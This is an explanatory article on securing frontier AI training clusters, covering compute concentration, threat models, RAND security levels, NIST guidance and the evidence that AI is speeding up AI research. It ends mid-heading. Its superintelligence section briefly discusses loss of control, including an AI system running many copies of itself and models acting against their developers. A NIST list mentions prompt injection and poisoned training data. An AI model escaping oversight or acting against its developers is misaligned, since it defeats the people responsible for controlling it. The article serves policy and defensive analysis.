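# Security threats to large AI training clusters and the risk from superintelligence

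## Training clusters, threat models and superintelligence: the basic terms

A training cluster consists of thousands of AI chips connected by fast networks so that they work, in effect, as one machine for training a model. Companies house these clusters in data centres, and a small number of very large ones produce frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Operators have commercial reasons to protect their clusters, since the equipment is expensive and the models are trade secrets. Some researchers and officials also treat cluster security as a matter of national defence, because they expect that a cluster will eventually produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every kind of thinking.

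The sites are very large. *Colossus 2*, a directory entry by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, puts the site's compute (processing power) at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, but Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection use them too, so a data centre is not the same thing as a training cluster and can hold the work of several companies. The largest site by power capacity is the Anthropic-Amazon one at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity*. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

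### Following one training run

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects to the outside world, the data storage zone holds datasets and models, the computing zone contains the chips, and administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else. The layout is adapted from an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling plant, the suppliers and the staff to a companion project.

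A training run begins when text, video, audio and documents arrive through a data transfer node, a gateway in the access zone for moving large volumes of data quickly, and go into the storage zone. Software then converts this data into tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

In the computing zone the model starts out as billions of numbers, its weights, which do not yet encode anything useful. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and takes a different portion of the data. It predicts the next token, measures the error, and works out a gradient for every weight: how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the error. The groups then pool their gradients over the network, and all of them apply the same update. In its simplest form the rule is:

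new weights = old weights − (step size × average of the gradients from all groups)

The cluster repeats this for weeks or months. Engineers usually split the model as well, spreading the arithmetic of one layer over several chips or giving different layers to different chips. The chips therefore depend on one another at every step, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips, points out that a fault in a single node (one server) can disturb the whole run. Some clusters span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places over dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together.

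Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keep changing the code during a training run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run as a sequence of up to five stages: a small warm-up on text, the main stage on a broad body of text, a stage with more science, code or images, a stage with much longer documents, and an optional final refinement. One job on 1,000 chips stopped and restarted so often in ten days that it amounted to 28 separate runs. Over three months, engineers on the company's platform deliberately interrupted jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data. Many people therefore have legitimate reasons to alter a run in progress.

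Hardware also fails. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. A checkpoint holds the weights, the internal records of the optimiser (the algorithm that applies the updates) and the state of the random number generators, so that the run can resume from that point as if it had not been interrupted. These files often reach terabytes. Wan and colleagues report that operators commonly save every 30 minutes or every 100 training steps. Their own system saves at every step and slows the run by less than one per cent. It kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips doing productive work for up to 97 per cent of the elapsed time.

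Restarting thousands of machines by hand would be impractical, so scheduling software in the management zone detects faults, isolates the affected machines and relaunches jobs from the last checkpoint. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor the machine, cut and restore its power, and replace its most basic software. These controllers work independently of the server's operating system and are connected by a separate management network. Anyone who controls that network has deep access to every machine in the cluster.

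After training, the company moves the weights to wherever the model will run. That may be another part of the same facility, where an AI gateway in the access zone receives customer requests and passes them to servers running the model. The company may also keep the model for its staff, or let another organisation run a copy on its own premises.

### Threat models and what security protects

Engineers who want to defend such a system start from a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, from whom, by what routes harm could come, and with what consequences. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote one for frontier AI companies on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from those companies. It shows the four parts at work:

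- **Asset:** the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes in and the outputs that come out.
- **Attacker:** chiefly the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.
- **Route:** insiders (people or programs with legitimate access that they could misuse), compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, network attacks, hostile inputs to the AI system, and side channels, which are physical traces such as radio emissions that give away what a machine is computing.
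- **Consequence:** a rival acquires a model able to automate AI research, or prevents the owner from having one.

A change in one part of a threat model can change the defences. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. How many of those rules apply depends on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or sabotage as well.

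Security engineers sort what they protect under three headings: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. The most obvious way it can fail at a cluster is through theft of a model. A thief copies the weights, or a checkpoint containing them, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are so valuable. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but someone with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

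Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner intended. If somebody alters a cluster's training data, code or weights, the run may still finish on time but produce a different model from the one its makers think they have. A model can also be corrupted without an attacker, because chips sometimes produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day run to it, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM*. Because the chips average their gradients, one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update that every machine applies. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines in one such case.

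Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it. In a training cluster, it fails when a run halts. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the loss of a single node can set off a cascade that stops weeks of training, and they count attacks on power and cooling among the ways to deny service. Checkpoints limit the lost work. If the run saves one every half hour, an ordinary fault sets it back by at most half an hour plus the time to restart, provided that the saved copies are sound and replacement machines are available.

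These aims can conflict. Spare checkpoints help a training run recover, but each is another copy of the weights to protect, and RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways weights can be stolen.

### Superintelligence and its three dangers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their definition requires a large advantage across a wide range of tasks, so a system that outdid every mathematician but only matched people at planning or persuasion would not qualify. Superintelligence also differs from a "frontier model" in that it may never exist, whereas some model is always at the frontier.

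The definition covers only a system's ability, not who directs it or for what purpose. When writers discuss those questions, they often conflate three dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish.

One danger is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable AI system to cause destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the examples of terrorists using AI to build biological weapons or to attack power grids and water systems. Misuse does not require superintelligence, since a much weaker system could already make such attacks easier.

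Dominance is a risk even if the system does exactly what its owners want. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could speed up all its later military innovation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser advantage that would let that state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A greater one, which they call a "strategic monopoly", would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the state's will.

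In the remaining case, people lose control of the AI system itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues say could happen in three ways. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back. An individual might deliberately release an AI agent without safeguards. Or control might fail by accident during what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and human oversight might not keep up.

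These categories can overlap. Somebody who releases an agent with orders to survive and spread has misused it and has also caused a loss of control. A government might knowingly accept a greater risk of losing control to achieve dominance before its rivals. The distinction still matters for security, because a defence against one danger may do nothing about another. Guards and encryption that keep terrorists away from the weights do not restrain the state that owns the cluster. They may help somewhat against a model that acts against its developers. Thiergart and colleagues class such a model as a distinct kind of insider and judge that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states.

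### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND worked with experts to draw up two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defences. Operational capacity (OC) describes the people, time, money and access behind an attack. A system at a given security level (SL) should withstand attackers at the OC level with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces both sets of definitions, which are outlined below.

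| | Attacker | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1, amateur attempts: one person with limited security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | An SL1 system can likely thwart hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks. |
| 2 | OC2, professional opportunists: one broadly capable person spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using tools already in hand. | An SL2 system can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks. |
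| 3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources exploits significant access. | An SL3 system can likely thwart criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. |
| 4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: 100 specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with state resources behind them. | An SL4 system can likely thwart most of the routine operations of leading state-backed groups. |
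| 5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion. | For an SL5 system, one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most of these top-priority operations. |

RAND says SL4 defenses will "likely" work, but only that SL5 defenses could plausibly be claimed to. The OC levels mark thresholds on a continuum, and they grade operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. OC3 awkwardly combines outside gangs with trusted employees, which RAND grouped together because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

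RAND designed the levels only for the theft of weights and explicitly left out integrity and availability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since applied the same five classes of attacker to research knowledge, and note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. Thiergart and colleagues use SL5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so in their standard it also covers protection against a corrupted model or a halted training run.

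## Why concentrated computing power is said to raise the stakes

People who treat cluster security as a matter of national defence mostly rely on a single argument, though they rarely set it out in full. It has five premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster.
2. Few sites can hold such a cluster, and few organisations own one.
3. Training produces a file, the model's weights, which anyone with access can copy.
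4. AI may soon speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one.
5. Whoever first has superintelligence, or the system itself, could gain decisive power.

The conclusion is that a few buildings become targets for theft and for attack by rivals, as well as a source of danger in their own right. An objection can defeat one part of this conclusion without affecting the others. For instance, if a company can continue training elsewhere, bombing one of its buildings achieves little, but a thief can still benefit from stealing a file from that building even if other buildings hold copies.

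### From Aschenbrenner to the 2026 versions

The best-known early version of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to ten million in 2028. He thought that by about 2027 AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers and speed up progress in algorithms about tenfold. He feared that China would steal the weights just before that happened, and he wanted the United States to lock down its laboratories and keep its lead.

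His cluster forecast for 2026 was about right. He had predicted a site drawing roughly a gigawatt and costing tens of billions of dollars, and in August Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. His 2028 figure looks too high, because the largest site Epoch AI projects for the start of that year, Meta's Hyperion, would have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

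In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but argued that a state racing for a monopoly gives its rivals a reason to sabotage its data centres, so the lead he wanted would itself be dangerous. They also emphasise chips more than he did, arguing that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's strength depends partly on how many agents it can run at once.

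By 2026, defence modellers had taken up the argument. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of AI as an instrument of national power, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. The researchers list what a country needs for AI (chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers) and treat each item as something a rival could degrade. The model is qualitative, so it maps the connections without measuring how much any of them matters. The more consequential change in 2026 was that outside evaluators tried to measure the premise about AI research, which Aschenbrenner could only forecast.

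### Enormous clusters in few hands

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and most of that growth came from building larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates the size of current sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its figures for the largest sites in late 2026 appear below, with Huawei's Horinger site for comparison. Figures marked "projected" are forecasts made in mid-2026.

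| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection | 1,475,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 1,000,000 (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,000,000 (projected) |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not listed | not listed | 990,000 (projected) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 820,000 (projected) |
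| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | various | 81,000 |

Only Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have held the record for the largest site since August 2024. Some developers use chips at sites that other companies own. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, an older Memphis site with about 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An attack on one owner's building could therefore affect several developers, and a developer's models may be stored in buildings with different owners and guards.

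Few companies can find that much electricity in one place. Epoch AI projected in August that Colossus 2 would reach about 1,531 megawatts early in 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion. Its owner installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly.

Even the largest site, though, holds a small share of the world's compute. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's account of its data, puts global capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, of which the sites it had mapped held 26 per cent. New Carlisle, the largest site at the time, had about 690,000, or 3.4 per cent of the total. The largest site's share is not obviously rising. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the record for a single site has grown at the same pace. Most AI chips are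 outside the best-known sites, so the argument that concentration raises the stakes has to rest on the size of cluster that a frontier training run needs.

On that measure, the gap between the United States and China is wide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips would fill the racks. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. Their 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity as it stood in August. Using Epoch AI's newer figure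 for Colossus 2 lowers the central estimate to about 5.5 per cent.

Horinger is fairly representative of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts and projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The shortage extends beyond this site. Huawei is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), and US export controls limit its ability to catch up.

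**Training over several sites**, as Microsoft already does, weakens the premise that only a few buildings matter. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus that each include several campuses. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* singled out Google for its skill at multi-site training, though it ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster of 2025. The most ambitious claim comes from China, where a network that opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities. Its operators claim 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but the source for this figure is a company blog, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, and it deserves caution until somebody trains a frontier model that way. Epoch AI also defines "sites" somewhat loosely, counting buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre whether or not a network joins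 them.

Defenders of the argument can reply that one company still controls the computing power even if it is spread across five sites. They can also point out that the chips in an ordinary training run depend on one another, so losing one site may halt the others until engineers reorganise the run. This second point is weaker if the company has planned for the loss. Using several sites also does not prevent theft of the model's weights, and may make it easier because there are more copies to steal.

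**Cheaper algorithms** threaten the premise that frontier training needs an enormous cluster. Aschenbrenner himself estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. Suppose that rate continues and the methods spread. A site with one-fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is roughly where Cottier and Bye place Horinger, could then repeat today's largest possible training run after t years, where

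3.2^t = 14, so t ≈ 2.3 years

The usual reply is that the owner of the larger cluster also has better algorithms and will use them to train a stronger model. That is true, so the premise holds for the most capable models, but it fails after a couple of years for any fixed level of ability. A giant cluster therefore remains an advantage for a state that seeks dominance, because such a state needs to be ahead of its rivals. A terrorist only needs a model good enough to help build a weapon, and the cost of training one keeps falling.

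The next generation of training runs may be too large for any existing site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written before Colossus 2 reached its present size, projected that the largest run might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. No existing site has that many, so developers would have to wait for larger sites, such as those Epoch AI expects in late 2027, or join several together.

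### What a copied file is worth

The argument assumes that weights can be copied, which nobody disputes, and that the copy would be worth a great deal to the thief. The growing use of compute for running models complicates the second assumption. Much of the capacity in the table may be serving customers instead of training models. A single copy of a model needs only a small part of a cluster to run, so companies can spread this work over many sites. To the extent that a data centre serves customers, its size is a poor guide to how much frontier training depends on it.

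Defenders can use this point in their own favor. If AI systems are to do AI research, someone has to run thousands of them, and each will also need chips for its experiments. The largest clusters would then matter as much after training as during it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), guesses that AI companies can use about 10,000 times more compute on their own models than ordinary users can.

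But this defence makes theft less rewarding for some thieves. Horinger could run about one-fourteenth as many copies of the same model as Colossus 2. A state that stole the weights to automate its research would still be short of chips, and the shortage would be worse if chips were more concentrated. It might have more to gain from sabotaging the leader's cluster. A criminal group that wanted one capable hacker would not have this problem, since it could rent or buy enough hardware for a single copy.

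Open-weight models, which anyone may download, also raise doubt about how much a stolen model is worth. The best of them, mostly Chinese, trail the leading closed models by months. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes rising use of open models that need relatively little compute, and notes that Chinese chips have begun to power both training runs and popular models. If a comparable model will be free in half a year, a thief who spends years and a lot of money stealing a closed one gains only a short lead.

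The leading companies keep stronger models for internal use, so the gap between public models understates their lead. How much that lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year's lead did before. Whether open models weaken the case for the prize therefore depends largely on whether AI is accelerating AI research.

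### Does AI speed up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates what AI systems can do, and its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

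The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that different treatments of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

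The faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR's staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

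A rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures and links it to these models. On its best-fitting account, they jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A new technique could produce that pattern without help from AI researchers. This explanation fits METR's result less well, because the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, though the technique may have taken time to produce gains.

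Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had. It based the decision on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more guarded about earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*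 (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, examined its own work and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

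Weeks later its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports the remark and recalls that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written DeepMind off as a frontier laboratory in August. Kavukcuoglu had that reputation to repair and therefore a reason to sound confident, so the October measurements deserve more weight than his interview. Those measurements also cover a different company from METR's. Both findings can be correct if Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or if its unreleased models account for the difference. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate.

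Measuring how much code researchers produce does little to show how much AI speeds up coding. In July, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in code output among Anthropic's researchers fits two very different situations. AI might make coding at least 23 times faster while extra code has limited value, so researchers spend the time they save on other work. Or AI might speed up coding much less, and researchers write more code because it is so useful to them.

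AI has done less well in direct tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. This suggests that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. It does not contradict METR, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can speed up researchers without having the ideas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure, so the trend may also be hard to follow from outside.

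For the argument about clusters, the important question is whether the acceleration will feed on itself. Cotra thinks that a doubling of overall progress implies a much greater speed-up of the researchers. She treats a model's ability as the product of two things, training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

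1 + 3 = 2 × (1 + 1)

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. That progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally and the supply of compute does not grow, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If better models keep raising that number, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

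Each step enlarges the uncertainty in METR's figure. With the same equal shares, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would require algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to become about 2.6 times as productive. An overall speed-up of 3 would require factors of 5 and 25. METR would not find either case surprising, yet they imply very different futures. But forecasters have so far been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

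The premise that AI may soon speed up AI research is better supported than it was in 2024, though the evidence is mixed. One leading company probably has a substantial speed-up, while another measured none in October. The claim that a small lead will become a large one depends on the speed-up compounding, for which there is much less evidence.

### From a lead to decisive power

The last premise has the least evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with examples of military technology that superintelligence might make possible: sensors that reveal the position of every nuclear submarine, ways of finding every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops retaliation. They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The examples illustrate how a lead in AI could upset nuclear deterrence if the technology worked, but they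 aren't evidence of how likely that is.

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither prevented the Soviet Union from building its own nor gained control over Soviet policy. This is some reason to doubt that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Weapon designs also have to be built and tested, and faster research does not by itself speed up factories, test ranges or shipyards. Defenders of the idea can answer that the early American arsenal was small, whereas superintelligence would improve many technologies at once, including manufacturing. Even so, a lead of a few months might be too short to put those improvements to use.

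The argument can hold even if decisive power is unlikely, because governments may act on the fear of it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A rival could target a data centre because it believes the computing power there could be decisive, even if that belief is false.

If the AI system itself gains power, concentration could both raise and lower the risk. A large cluster would give an uncontrolled system the chips to run thousands of copies of itself and the fast networks to coordinate them. But the cluster's owners would have only a few places to watch and, if necessary, switch off. Spreading training over many sites protects a company against bombs but would make monitoring and shutdown harder.

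## How the threats differ from those to ordinary data centres

Much of what companies have learned from protecting ordinary data centres also applies to training clusters. Scientific supercomputers are more similar to training clusters because they also connect thousands of machines through fast networks, though scientists use them mostly for simulations. The table compares typical facilities of each kind, but real sites often mix them. For example, a cloud company may rent out ordinary servers in one hall and train a model in the next.

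| | Company data centre | Scientific supercomputer | Frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Customer records, business software, access to money | Research data, computing time, sometimes state secrets | Weights, checkpoints, training methods and data, computing time |
| Likely attackers | Mostly criminals; spies in a few industries | Criminals and spies, often using a real scientist's account | Leading states, insiders, criminals, possibly the AI system itself |
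| Traffic | Much of it crosses the outer boundary, where firewalls inspect it | Mostly between machines, at high speed | The same on a larger scale, plus customers' requests if the site also serves models |
| Monitoring | Standard tools on each machine | Patchy, because the tools fit badly or slow the work | Patchy among the chips, heavier at the gateway |
| Recovery | Restore backups or switch to spare systems | Rebuild the machine and rerun the jobs | Restart from a sound checkpoint; a stolen copy stays stolen |
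| Who bears the loss | The company and its customers | Researchers and their funders | The company, and possibly rival firms, the public and other countries |

### Who attacks, and for what

Most people who break into company systems want money. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, and 48 per cent of them involved ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment. The sums are modest by the standards of AI companies. The median ransom paid was $139,875, and IBM puts the average cost of a breach at about $6 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Utilities are an exception, as espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of their breaches.

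A criminal who fails at one company can try another, so a firm gains a lot by being slightly harder to rob than its neighbours. That helps less when a site holds one of the world's few frontier models and a state wants that particular model. For this reason, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) centres its threat model on capable states and sophisticated insiders, and it predicts that the threat will grow as models improve.

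Supercomputers attract criminals and probably spies. In May 2020, intruders spread through research centres across Europe by moving between machines on which the same scientists had accounts. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that investigators had found software for mining cryptocurrency, which suggested that the intruders were criminals. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) recalls leading the response at the University of Bath and suspects that the mining was camouflage.

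The other case is larger and less certain. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, by CNN's Yee, describes an offer to sell more than 10 petabytes of data from a state centre in Tianjin, including documents marked secret and images of missiles. CNN could not verify the theft, though experts who saw samples thought them genuine. The seller claimed to have extracted the data over about six months, an average of roughly 55 terabytes a day.

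In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and a thief will struggle to move them covertly. But at the transfer rate alleged in the Tianjin case, a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model in under an hour. That theft may have been hidden by the large files that a scientific centre routinely sends out, which a training cluster has less reason to send. Size therefore protects weights only if the owner limits and monitors outgoing traffic. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits as an option for high-security sites.

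### What NIST adds to its advice on supercomputers

Before it turned to AI, NIST described supercomputers in *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) as machines whose builders put speed ahead of nearly everything else. Scientists accept security as long as it does not noticeably slow their work. Operators spend their money on one excellent machine rather than on a spare, and they often leave users to back up their own data. Security tools written for laptops and single servers are poorly suited to these machines because searching petabytes of files for malware takes too long and slows running jobs.

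The July 2026 draft keeps the earlier division into four zones, and Guo and Tomlinson examine what changes when the machine trains and serves AI. The access zone changes most. A supercomputer admits researchers with accounts, but an AI data centre may also take requests from the public, so an attacker can pose as a customer. Operators therefore need to log requests and answers, which creates much more data to monitor in the management zone. The newest AI sites are also much larger than the fastest scientific machines, which makes intrusions harder to detect because staff have to pick out signs of them from a steady stream of hardware faults.

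The draft lists threats and challenges under 14 headings. Several of them also appear in the 2024 advice, including compromised suppliers, insiders, denial of service, and tenants of a shared machine who spy on one another. Others are more specific to AI:

- customers who query a model in bulk for distillation, which means training a second model on its outputs;
- inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions;
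- poisoned training data, and ready-made models from outside that somebody has tampered with;
- interception of traffic between sites that train a model together;
- AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as insiders because they act autonomously.

A few headings, such as compliance with privacy law and chips that silently miscalculate, describe difficulties rather than attacks. The draft identifies firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, as one of the most significant threats. It does not otherwise rank the threats or estimate how likely each one is, so a company with a limited budget would have to set its own priorities.

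Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk, yet NIST is covering personnel separately, along with buildings, plant controls and suppliers. An attack can cross that division, since a contractor who services the cooling may work a few metres from the servers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank New America, covers physical access and geopolitics in the same framework as hardware, networks, models and software.

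The draft is strongest on sites that several organisations share. The customer wants privacy, the model's owner wants to keep the weights from the customer and the building's operator, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either of them. None of the three can fully check the protections it depends on. Frontier developers face this problem too. Anthropic, for example, uses chips that SpaceXAI owns.

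Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. NIST's advice is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the US government has made earlier NIST publications binding on contractors and may do the same with this one. The paper adds that the draft's security measures fall more heavily on operators than on customers or model owners.

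### Where existing standards stop fitting

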